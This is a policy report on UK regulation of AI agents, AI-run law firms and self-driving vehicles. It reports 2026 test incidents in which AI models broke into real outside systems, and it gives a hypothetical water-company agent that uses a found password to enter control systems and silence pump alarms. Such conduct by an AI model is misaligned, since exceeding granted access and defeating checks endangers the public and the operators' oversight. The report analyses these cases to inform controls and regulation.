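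A record of the agent's actions is essential in a dispute. If the agent booked a flight, the record should include the user's exact request, the flights the agent found, the screen it showed the user and what the user approved. The agent's provider will normally hold this record, but it may also be the company the user is complaining about. Users should therefore be able to download a copy at any time. Data protection law gives them a right to their personal data, but a company usually has a month to respond, which could be too late to change a booking.

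The user also needs to know who pays the agent's provider. If the agent is free to use, and one airline pays the provider £10 for each booking while another pays nothing, the provider has a reason to make the agent recommend the first airline's £184 flight over an equally good one for £176. The user might be happy with the flight and never learn that a cheaper one was available. A general notice that the provider "may earn commission" would not reveal this. The agent should say, next to the recommendation, whether the airline is paying and whether that affected the choice.

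## Loss of control of AI agents in essential services

An AI agent that goes wrong inside a water company or a hospital could harm thousands of people who had no say in using it, whereas a personal agent that books the wrong flight mostly affects the person who chose to use it. On 26 October 2026 the House of Lords added a clause about this risk to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The clause deals specifically with AI agents, which is unusual in UK law, but it will impose no requirements until ministers make further regulations.

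### The test incidents of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber security tests. In these tests, a model attacks a practice target so the company can learn how dangerous the model might be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

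Testers can give a model a lot of freedom in a sealed environment because nothing it does there should affect anything outside. If the seal is broken and nobody has checked it, the model keeps that freedom and the testers don't know they need to watch it more closely. An agent can evidently do damage in someone else's system without being deceptive. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

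These events had some influence on official advice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security, published guidance on agents in August. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC wrote the guidance because of a series of recent incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" by AI systems.

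In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister Narayan (2026) warned more generally of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", but did not mention any company's test. Before the tests, the head of MI5 had warned about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing.

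### A power to make rules later

The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to protect the computer systems they depend on. The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords debated it a week later at report stage, which is usually a bill's last chance for major changes in that House.

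The Bill does not appear to be law yet. The Commons must agree to the Lords' changes before a bill can receive royal assent, and KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) still called it a bill in December. The same article cites a report that enforcement is not expected until 2028.

The clause allows regulations to give ministers "functions" (legal powers and duties) where the compromise of a system may stem from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The word "may" would let ministers use these powers before the cause is proven. Waiting for proof would take too long, because in the first hours after a pump fails, the operator may not know whether an agent, a hacker or a faulty sensor caused it. But "may" could also extend the powers to almost any failure of a system that has an agent connected to it.

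Losing oversight is also different from losing control. A company loses oversight if an agent works all weekend while the person assigned to watch it is off sick, even if the stop button still works. If someone presses the button and the agent carries on, the company has lost control. Ministers might not define the terms this way, because the clause leaves definitions to the regulations. "AI agent" is also hard to define. A broad definition might include software that has adjusted water pressure automatically for 20 years, while one that covers only language models might soon be out of date.

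Regulations could also provide for inspections and penalties. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse, though its actual breadth will depend on the regulations. For the Bill's ordinary security duties, the version first introduced to Parliament set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could use a similar limit for the AI duties, but a limit based on turnover would be far higher for a global technology firm than for a regional water company.

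### The four measures in the government's factsheet

A government factsheet on agentic AI resilience sets out four measures that the regulations could contain. Each leaves a good deal to decide.

| Measure | What it could mean in practice | What the regulations would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | An operator limits what its agents can reach and proves that it can stop them | Whether every agent needs the same controls, or only those that could disrupt a service |
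| Notifying affected organisations | An operator warns others whose systems its agent has entered | How soon, and how certain the operator must be |
| Preserving evidence | Companies keep logs and other records after an incident | Which companies, which records and for how long |
| Expert review of incidents | Specialists establish what happened and why | Who appoints them, and whether they publish what they find |

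Notification and preservation of evidence are the most distinctive of these. Operators already have general security duties, but the records of an agent's actions are often spread across several companies, and nobody can review an incident properly if one of them has deleted its records.

In October Narayan said the government was also considering how to identify and report near misses, in which an agent does something dangerous but causes no serious harm. The clause might not cover them. If an agent tries three times to enter a control system and fails, nothing has been compromised, but other operators would want to know about the attempts. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. Ministers could define "compromise" broadly enough to include failed attempts, but it would be simpler to mention near misses in the Bill.

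### Who falls within the Bill

The existing regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers, a minister said in the Lords debate of 14 July 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief. The Bill adds data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate individually, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

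Whether the current regulations cover an organisation depends on its size as well as its sector. For example, they cover a water company only if it supplies at least 200,000 people. They don't cover supermarkets or most local councils, although an agent that disrupted food deliveries or benefit payments could do a lot of harm. Banks answer to the financial regulators instead.

A company that only builds an AI model is not covered just because an operator uses a product based on it. Smith warns that the developer could still become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. This could happen even if the operator uses something built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

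The warning is plausible for some developers. As introduced, the Bill lets a regulator designate a company that supplies an operator directly, if an incident at the supplier could seriously disrupt essential services. An AI company that sells access to its model directly to a power station might meet that test. The warning is less convincing for open-weight models, because a developer is hardly a supplier in the ordinary sense when an operator downloads its model for free. If a software firm supplies the model to the operator, the regulator is more likely to designate that firm than the developer.

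The clause might not have applied to the incidents that preceded it, because an AI company testing its own model is not running an essential service. The new duties would probably have mattered only if the model had entered the systems of an organisation covered by the Bill, and even then they might have fallen mainly on the victim.

### The NCSC's advice on deploying agents

Until the regulations exist, the best guide to good security is the NCSC's interim advice, which formal guidance will replace. The advice isn't binding, but regulators already assess many essential services against another NCSC document, the Cyber Assessment Framework, so an operator that ignored the advice might have to explain why to its regulator.

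The first step is to decide how much autonomy the agent needs. Heaton calls this treating autonomy as "a dial, not a default". The NCSC distinguishes between a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and expects stronger controls as the agent acts more freely. An operator shouldn't rely on the safety features built into the model. Anthropic's test incidents support this advice, since the models' training did not stop them from attacking real systems.

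The remaining controls are mostly familiar from ordinary cyber security. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. A sandbox here is an isolated computing environment, not one of the regulators' testing schemes of the same name. Tight access controls let an agent read a pump's temperature but not switch the pump off. The summer's tests show why an operator needs both sandboxing and access controls, since access controls still limit what the agent can reach if the sandbox has a flaw.

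Each agent should also have its own account and credentials. If five agents and three engineers share one login, the log can't show which of them opened a valve, and the company can't block one agent without locking out everybody else. Logs should record actions, such as commands and logins, and shouldn't depend on the model's description of its reasoning, particularly as the AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

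Finally, the operator needs a kill switch, and should test both the switch and its staff's ability to run the service without the agent.

The NCSC has also published joint guidance with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Osborne Clarke notes that the guidance links agents to risks organisations already face, including access control, incident response and supply chains. A water company, for example, probably has staff who know how to manage a contractor's access to a treatment works and can apply much of the same discipline to an agent.

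### A water company's maintenance agent

Suppose a company that supplies water to 900,000 people uses an AI agent to plan maintenance for its 400 pumps. The agent reads sensor data, orders parts and books engineers. It can see the pumps' alarm settings but isn't allowed to change them. A software firm built the agent on an AI company's model.

Early one Tuesday, a run of false overheating alarms prevents the agent from finishing the week's schedule. It finds an engineer's password in an old repair document, logs in to the control system and starts raising the temperature at which each pump's alarm sounds. It changes the first pump's setting at 2.15am and another every five minutes. The password also works on a neighbouring water company's system, where the agent changes the settings for two more pumps. No attacker is involved, and the agent assesses the schedule as on track.

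If the agent has its own identity, the company can set a rule that no engineer's account may log in from the agent's server. A login that breaks this rule sets off an alert, and the duty engineer stops the agent at 2.38am, after it has changed the alarms on five pumps. If the agent routinely works through engineers' accounts, the log shows an engineer adjusting alarms at night, which might well be normal. The day shift notices at 8am, by which time the agent has changed the alarms on 70 pumps. Any of those pumps could now overheat without warning.

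To shut down the agent, the duty engineer should first disconnect its server from the network, because closing the agent's program might leave commands in a queue and switching off the server would erase its working memory. Next, the company should withdraw the agent's access, change the engineer's password and cancel anything the agent has scheduled. It can then restore the alarm settings from a saved copy and send people to check the pumps. The water has to keep flowing throughout, so the kill switch must stop the agent without stopping the pumps. A company that has never rehearsed this may discover only during an incident that the agent and the pumps depend on the same server.

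The current regulations focus on incidents that significantly disrupt a service, and no customer has lost water. The Bill, as introduced, would also cover incidents likely to have a significant impact. It would require a first notice to the regulator within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. If this incident qualifies, the first notice would be due early on Wednesday and the full report early on Friday.

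The neighbouring company needs to know much sooner, because two of its pumps have unreliable alarms and its staff don't know this. A phone call at 2.45am would help them more than a careful report on Wednesday. Other water companies may use the same agent, but only the software firm knows which ones do. A duty to notify affected organisations will therefore work poorly unless the software firm must also pass the warning on.

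Three organisations hold the evidence about the incident. The water company has the login records, alarm settings and sensor data. The software firm has the agent's instructions and a list of its actions, and the AI company knows which version of the model was running. Suppose the software firm deletes its records after 30 days and the expert review starts six weeks after the incident. The reviewers will know from the water company's records what the agent did, but perhaps not what its instructions were, so they may not be able to tell whether the instructions or the model were at fault.

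The water company can reduce this risk by requiring both suppliers, in their contracts, to preserve their records as soon as it reports an incident. The AI company's promise to do so matters most if it only builds the model, because the new duties may not apply to it. If the water company deals only with the software firm, a contract won't help much unless that firm has secured the same promise from the AI company.

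If the records are intact, experts reviewing the incident could recreate the situation and run the agent through it 100 times. If the agent uses the password in eight of those runs, a company that tested the same situation once before launch would have had a 92% chance of missing the problem. With 20 tests, the chance would still have been about 19%. The reviewers could then tell other operators how much testing is enough. They can't run this experiment if the AI company has retired that version of the model, so preserving evidence may have to include keeping the model available.

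Removing the password from the repair document would have been the easiest safeguard in this example. Reviews of serious incidents often make similarly mundane recommendations, which is a good reason to share them.

### Arguments over the clause

An incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers are working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on a plan for responding to such an incident. They also expect some attacks and accidents to get through, as Collins (2026) reports in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, alongside Narayan's call for more action on unauthorised activity by agents.

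There was also a practical reason to act in October. The Bill was close to the end of its passage, and if ministers had waited until they could write detailed duties, they would have needed another bill, perhaps the general AI bill that some MPs and peers want. Technical rules written in a hurry might soon have become outdated. The power lets ministers consult operators before writing the rules and amend them later without a new Act.

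Smith objects mainly to the process. Peers debated the amendment just a week after it was tabled, and Smith expected that debate to be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House. The Commons still has to consider the Lords' changes, but usually does so quickly. As with the regulations on automated decisions, Parliament can't normally amend what ministers propose, so MPs may never get to argue over what counts as losing control of an agent.

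In July the minister told peers that the existing regulations had a "precise" scope and that the government regulated "only where we must". The new power covers only agents and compromised systems, but what ministers could do about them is much less precise. Travers Smith notes that many of the Bill's main reforms need secondary legislation, so the AI clause isn't unusual in this respect. That hardly justifies the imprecision, because an operator can plan for a duty to report within 24 hours but not for a duty whose central terms are undefined.

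The technology trade body techUK (2026) raised a different concern in July, writing that as customers adopt agents, accountability is moving to "firms that were never structured to hold it". The comment predates the clause, but the clause's evidence and notification duties could speed up that shift. The complaint deserves more sympathy when it comes from a ten-person software firm than when it comes from a supplier that sells an agent to run part of a water network and then objects to keeping records of what the agent did.

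Smith also fears that extra rules will delay Britain's access to the best models, which are nearly all foreign. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. These figures predate any duty under the clause, so they don't measure the effect it would have. A developer worried about the new rules might be less likely to keep its model out of the whole country than to forbid its use in power stations and waterworks, which might be the right result for some models.

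Other critics want the government to go further. In September, peers called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On this view, a kill switch would solve only half the problem because Britain relies on foreign technology. A minister could order a British water company to disconnect an agent, but would find it much harder to switch off a model running in an American data centre. A foreign supplier could also withdraw a model that a British service depends on. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Woollacott (2026) also asked whether the October pledges went far enough.

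The objection about definitions is the strongest, and ministers could answer much of it while keeping the power. They could publish draft regulations before the Commons considers the Lords' changes, with examples showing which incidents would count. The incident with the water company's agent would be a useful example because it involved no attacker and disrupted nothing, but could have left 70 pumps without a working alarm until morning.

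## An AI-driven law firm authorised by the solicitors' regulator

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA called it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. A business needs authorisation to conduct court cases for clients in England and Wales, so the SRA could examine Garfield before it offered this service. A water company, by contrast, can usually start using an AI agent without asking a regulator first.

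Philip Young, a City litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young told the Law Gazette that the system, built on a large language model, could handle everything in a small debt claim except the oral argument. The firm's cheapest product was a £2 reminder letter. Small claims are generally worth £10,000 or less, and a solicitor's ordinary fees can easily exceed the debt.

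### A claim for £3,400

Suppose a joiner fits out a café, sends an invoice for £3,400 and never gets paid. Garfield would take the joiner through roughly the stages below. They follow court procedure and the firm's own list of steps, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025). The last column shows what a solicitor would need to look for.

| Stage | What the system does | What the joiner approves | What a solicitor should check |
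|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Collects the invoice and details of the job | That the details are right | That the debt is recent enough to claim, usually within six years |
| Letters | Drafts a reminder, then a formal warning of a claim | Sending each letter | The sum, the interest and the deadline for a reply |
| Claim | Drafts the court claim | The contents, with a signed statement that they are true | That the claim names the right defendant and has a legal basis |
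| Reply | Guides the joiner through an admission or a defence | Whether to accept an admission, or how to respond to a defence | That the response covers every point, including any counterclaim |
| Trial documents | Drafts a witness statement and assembles the evidence | That the statement is accurate | That nothing important is missing or invented |
| Hearing | Leaves the oral argument to a person | Who will speak | Whether the joiner needs a barrister |

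The joiner and the solicitor would catch different mistakes. The joiner would probably notice if a letter wrongly demanded £4,300, but might not notice that the claim names the café's manager instead of the company that owes the money. A judgment against the manager would be useless. If solicitors no longer check every document, the client's approval won't replace the legal check.

### The SRA's safeguards

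Before authorising Garfield, the SRA asked how it would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Its announcement then described five main safeguards:

- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases.
- Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards, including everything the system produces.
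- The firm must carry a minimum level of insurance.
- Claims get extra oversight during the launch phase, and the SRA monitors the firm closely afterwards.

The ban on case law is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because it works even if nobody is watching. It also has little downside, since few small debt claims depend on precedent. But it wouldn't stop the system from misreading a contract or inventing a delivery date.

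Naming solicitors gives particular people a strong reason to check the system, much as the senior managers regime does in banks. Insurance can compensate a client for a mistake, but only if the client discovers it. The monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge from outside. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* confirms that the SRA agreed monitoring arrangements with Garfield, but neither it nor the SRA's announcement specifies what the firm has to report.

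### From checking everything to checking a sample

At launch, Young was personally checking all of the system's outputs, but told the Law Gazette that this wouldn't be viable if the service became popular. The obvious alternative is to check a random sample.

If 1% of documents contain an error, a randomly chosen document has a 0.99 chance of being sound. The chance that 299 are all sound is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%, so checking 299 documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Having the same chance of finding rarer errors requires much larger samples.

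| Share of documents with an error | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who spotted only 39% of errors, as the programmers looking for hidden defects did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, would need 767 checks instead of 299.

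Suppose Garfield produces 10,000 documents a month and 100 contain an error. Checking a sample of 299 would catch about three of them, and the other 97 would go out. If the joiner's claim is one of the 97, the check could help the joiner only if the firm later works out what caused the three errors and searches its other files for the same fault. But if the error was a missed deadline for bringing the claim, the joiner may have lost the right to the money by then.

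A simple random sample would also include too few court claims. If only 2% of the firm's documents are court claims, a sample of 299 would include about six. Even if 5% of claims had an error, there would be a 74% chance that all six were sound. The firm would do better to check every court claim and sample the reminder letters.

Sampling is best at finding faults that the system repeats. In a fictional case study from the SRA's guidance *Effective supervision*, a property law firm keeps using a template after a developer changes its leases. The supervising partner never samples the work, and nobody notices the problem for more than five years. A few checks a month would probably have revealed it, but they could easily miss an error that affects one client in a thousand.

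### What the SRA's guidance allows

The SRA wrote most of this guidance for solicitors who supervise people. The SRA says checking a small sample may be reasonable when work is broadly low risk and standardised, provided the sample includes work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to see. But in another case study, a firm has too many files to check more than a small sample of its high-risk work. The SRA says this would not be effective supervision and that the firm should pay for enough supervisors.

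A reminder about an unpaid invoice seems to fit the first description. A disputed claim with a counterclaim is closer to the second, because it requires more judgement and the client could end up owing money.

Some of the guidance is hard to apply to software. The SRA expects supervisors to check more of a trainee's work than that of someone with a long record of doing it well. An AI system can build up a record too, but it may be a poor guide once the supplier changes the model, so a firm should go back to checking everything for a while after a significant update. The SRA also says supervision should always include direct discussion with the person doing the work, which has no obvious equivalent for an AI system. In a short passage on AI, the SRA requires "appropriate human review" but does not say how much is appropriate.

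### The Mazur ruling and misuse of AI

The SRA expanded its guidance on 12 June 2026, after the Court of Appeal's ruling in Mazur. The High Court had taken the strict view that only authorised individuals could conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. According to Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery*, Garfield said the High Court's judgment was driving firms to AI. The Court of Appeal then held that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor who keeps responsibility and properly directs and supervises the work. The Law Gazette commented that this principle "sits uneasily" with how legal work is evolving.

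Mazur was about human staff, but the SRA's account of direction suggests how a solicitor might supervise an AI system without reading every document. Solicitors must be able to show that they directed the progress of any given case. They can direct it through instructions for each case, or through a standard process that sends anything unusual to a supervisor. Garfield's fixed stages could be such a process, but only if the system recognises unusual cases. If it treats the café's complaint about faulty shelves as a routine refusal to pay, no solicitor may see the file.

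The SRA told solicitors in an August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. Much of the notice concerns lawyers who put invented cases before the courts. In Ayinde, which concerned this conduct, the court said that referring a lawyer who did this to their regulator would probably be appropriate. The Upper Tribunal has also warned that failures to supervise the use of AI are likely to lead to referrals, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*.

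The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. They included concerns about citations, supervision and confidentiality. The figure can't show how common misuse is, because it counts only reported cases. But it suggests that the SRA was right to stop Garfield from proposing case law. Ordinary firms using general AI tools don't have this restriction.

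### Garfield's record so far

Young told Legal IT Insider in 2025 that Garfield's customers range from sole traders to large companies. Other law firms also use it, and Young said in Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* that 60% of them were chasing their own unpaid bills rather than their clients'.

In June 2026 the firm announced its first trial win. Wandsworth County Court awarded £7,000 to a freelancer who had done HR work for a hospitality business, the Law Gazette reported. The freelancer used Garfield to write to the business, start the claim and contest a counterclaim. The system also prepared witness statements and trial bundles, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. A human barrister joined shortly before the three-hour hearing. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* put the client's cost at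 about £400.

Robbie (2026) reported in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer had overseen the work before the trial. This conflicts with the government's account, in which a regulated solicitor supervises the service. Robbie's statement might mean only that the client had no separate lawyer until the barrister arrived. If it were literally true, Garfield would have broken one of the main conditions of its authorisation.

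One win shows that the system can prepare a contested case well enough for a barrister to succeed with it, but it says very little about the error rate, which matters more when assessing sampling. Garfield could provide better evidence by publishing how many documents its solicitors check and correct, and how serious the mistakes are.

### Firms that followed

The SRA authorised Lawfairy later in 2025. It assesses immigration cases with fixed rules and uses generative AI only to support the interface (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). An assessment costs £149, and clients can pay separately for a solicitor. Lawfairy's first completed consumer case involved a Swiss national whose previous adviser had chosen the wrong visa category.

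Lawfairy is easier to test than a system built on a language model, because its rules should give the same answer to every client who enters the same facts. The rules can still be wrong or out of date, and clients can enter the wrong facts.

Conclusive Legal, which describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", opened on 24 November 2026 with SRA approval. It offers litigation at fixed prices, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). A platform that advises renters has also applied for a licence (Hilborne, 2026, *Platform eyes ABS licence in bid to plug advice gap for renters*), and a European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation for its legal work plans to apply next year (Hilborne, 2026, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*).

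### Licensing one firm at a time

Examining Garfield before launch let the SRA influence the product. The system leaves out case law and needs the client's approval at every step, restrictions that a general rule that lawyers must check their work would not have imposed. The SRA also learned how such a firm operates while it was still small, and Garfield learned what the regulator would accept.

Garfield's approval took eight months, and Young described the process as "a grilling". If SRA staff could examine five such firms at once, at eight months each, they would decide seven or eight applications a year and take eight years to decide sixty. Later applications should be quicker because the SRA can reuse the questions it asked Garfield, but a system for family or immigration cases would raise new ones.

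The government has responded with the AI Growth Lab for legal services, which opened for applications on 5 August 2026, according to the SRA's *Latest news releases and statements* (2026). The lab is advisory and helps firms understand the existing rules and put questions to several regulators together. That could save time on applications, but someone at the SRA still has to decide whether each firm's controls are good enough.

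The SRA can't watch every firm closely after authorisation. Eleonora Dimitrova points out in a Legal Futures guest article, *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), that the SRA looks for signs of unmanaged risk instead of auditing everything, and that complaints are the most visible trigger. Dimitrova argues that checking outputs is not a primary control, and expects supervisors to ask why a firm chose a system and what risks it identified beforehand. Those are sensible questions, but a firm can answer them well and still have a system that makes mistakes. Results from regular sampling would give the SRA evidence of how the system performs, and it could compare them across firms without reading thousands of files.

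Licensing has a further weakness, because the SRA authorises firms, not AI systems. Its rules let existing law firms adopt AI tools as long as they meet its standards, so a firm authorised 20 years ago could introduce a system much like Garfield's without the eight months of questions.

Some businesses don't need SRA authorisation. Under the regulator's guidance, pre-litigation work, legal advice about court proceedings and letters to the other side are unlikely to count as conducting litigation. A company could therefore sell the joiner an AI-written demand for £3,400 without SRA authorisation, though it might need other permissions. The government has cited four legal businesses as examples of AI improving access to justice, and three of them are unregulated, according to *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026). Consumer law still protects the customers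 of unregulated businesses, but the SRA's requirements for insurance and an accountable solicitor don't apply.

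## Self-driving vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for a vehicle in Great Britain that drives itself while nobody watches the road. The government plans to authorise the vehicles as well as check the companies behind them, whereas the SRA authorises law firms but not the AI systems they use. Most of the Act is not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), its guidance for companies that want to start sooner, says the rest is due to take effect in late 2027.

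### When a vehicle counts as driving itself

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The second condition rules out a human on the loop, so a vehicle isn't travelling autonomously if someone sits behind the wheel ready to take over, or watches a video feed ready to stop it, however well its software drives. A control room that only receives an alert when a tyre bursts probably isn't monitoring in this sense.

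To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car might pass on a motorway in dry weather but fail on a country lane in snow, so each authorisation has to specify the places and conditions in which the vehicle passes.

The definition addresses a common problem with human oversight: the person told to watch the machine may take the blame for its failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police found that the safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. Under the Act, nobody can blame the user of an authorised vehicle for failing to monitor it, because the vehicle passed the test on the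 assumption that nobody would monitor it. Drivers of cars that do not meet the test lack this protection, even if the software does most of the driving.

### Who answers for the vehicle

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register will name it, so the victim of a crash won't have to work out which of several suppliers to pursue.

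The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. This person can read a book, and does not commit an offence if the vehicle speeds or jumps a red light. This immunity covers only the way the vehicle drives. In other respects the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so they still need to be sober, licensed and insured. They can get a parking ticket if they walk away from a badly parked car. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions. They commit a separate offence if they switch the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

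A robotaxi may carry only passengers in the back seat. For these journeys, the Act lets ministers set up a licensing scheme for operators, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives roadworthiness and breakdowns as examples of what an operator would handle. Once the relevant section is in force, using a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control will be a crime unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

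### How long people take to resume control

Some vehicles will need a person to take over for part of a journey, for example where a motorway ends. The vehicle then issues a transition demand, which requires the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The Act requires ministers to make rules so that anyone who might legally be in charge, including a deaf person, can perceive the demand and has time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally during that period and give a second alert at the end of it. If the user still hasn't responded, perhaps because they have fallen asleep or had a heart attack, the vehicle must deal with that safely.

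Experiments show why a self-driving vehicle can't depend on its driver to take over quickly. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a motorway simulator, where the car drove itself and sometimes prompted them to resume control, never in an emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which a car at 70mph travels more than 800 metres.

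*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies, found a shorter average response time of 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies presented drivers with an imminent hazard, and drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent. They responded more slowly if they had been holding a device such as a phone.

Drivers who respond quickly may not respond safely. *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. All these results may be optimistic, because people in a simulator expect something to happen. Someone who has been reading for an hour on a real motorway may take longer.

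The Act doesn't specify how many seconds of warning a driver must get. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself, except in an emergency. Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in the 2017 experiment but not for the slowest, so the car's ability to stop safely matters at least as much as the length of the warning.

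Suppose a car is driving itself up the M6 at 70mph and gives its user ten seconds to take over before some roadworks.

| What happens | Is the user liable for the driving? |
|---|---|
| Before the demand, the car drives at 80mph | No, but the self-driving entity may face a penalty |
| Four seconds after the demand, the car illegally crosses a solid white line | No, because the ten seconds haven't run out |
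| The user takes over after eight seconds and carelessly hits a barrier | Yes, because the user is now driving |
| The user takes over when the car is already too close to the barrier to avoid it | No, if the user drives as well as a careful and competent driver could |
| The user sleeps through the demand and the car stops safely, but where stopping is illegal | Possibly, because the immunity ended with the ten seconds |
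| The user sleeps through the demand and the car stops dangerously across two lanes | No, if the stop breached the rules on dealing safely with a user who doesn't respond |

A user who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't ended. The best proof will be the car's data, which the user probably doesn't hold.

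### The careful and competent driver

Ministers will use a statement of safety principles to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough. The Act requires them to frame the principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will improve road safety overall. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding.

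Proving that a vehicle meets this standard is hard. About five people die for every billion miles driven on Britain's roads. A fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that. A hundred robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 120 years to cover that distance. A careful driver's rate is lower than the average, so showing that a fleet matches it would take even longer.

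Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence. For the pilots, the Department for Transport plans to audit how a company develops and runs its system, assess its written argument that the vehicle is safe, and test those claims on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Once the Act is fully implemented, ministers will also have to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. In the early reports, minor collisions and near misses will be more useful than deaths because they should be common enough to measure.

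### Withheld data, penalties and no-blame inspectors

A self-driving company will usually know about a fault before anyone else, so many of the Act's powers concern information. Ministers can require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities or private businesses such as insurers, as long as they specify the purpose. They can also demand documents and require staff to attend interviews.

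Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives ministers false safety information or fails to provide information it has a duty to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals can face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Ministers can require a company to nominate a person responsible for its information, and that person can be guilty alongside the company. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Under the financial regulators' senior managers regime, by contrast, a manager who fails to take reasonable steps mainly risks a fine or a ban.

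For other failures, ministers can order a company to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, which can depend on its turnover. They can also suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected fault. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so suspending it could stop thousands of cars from driving themselves. Users who couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension would keep their immunity.

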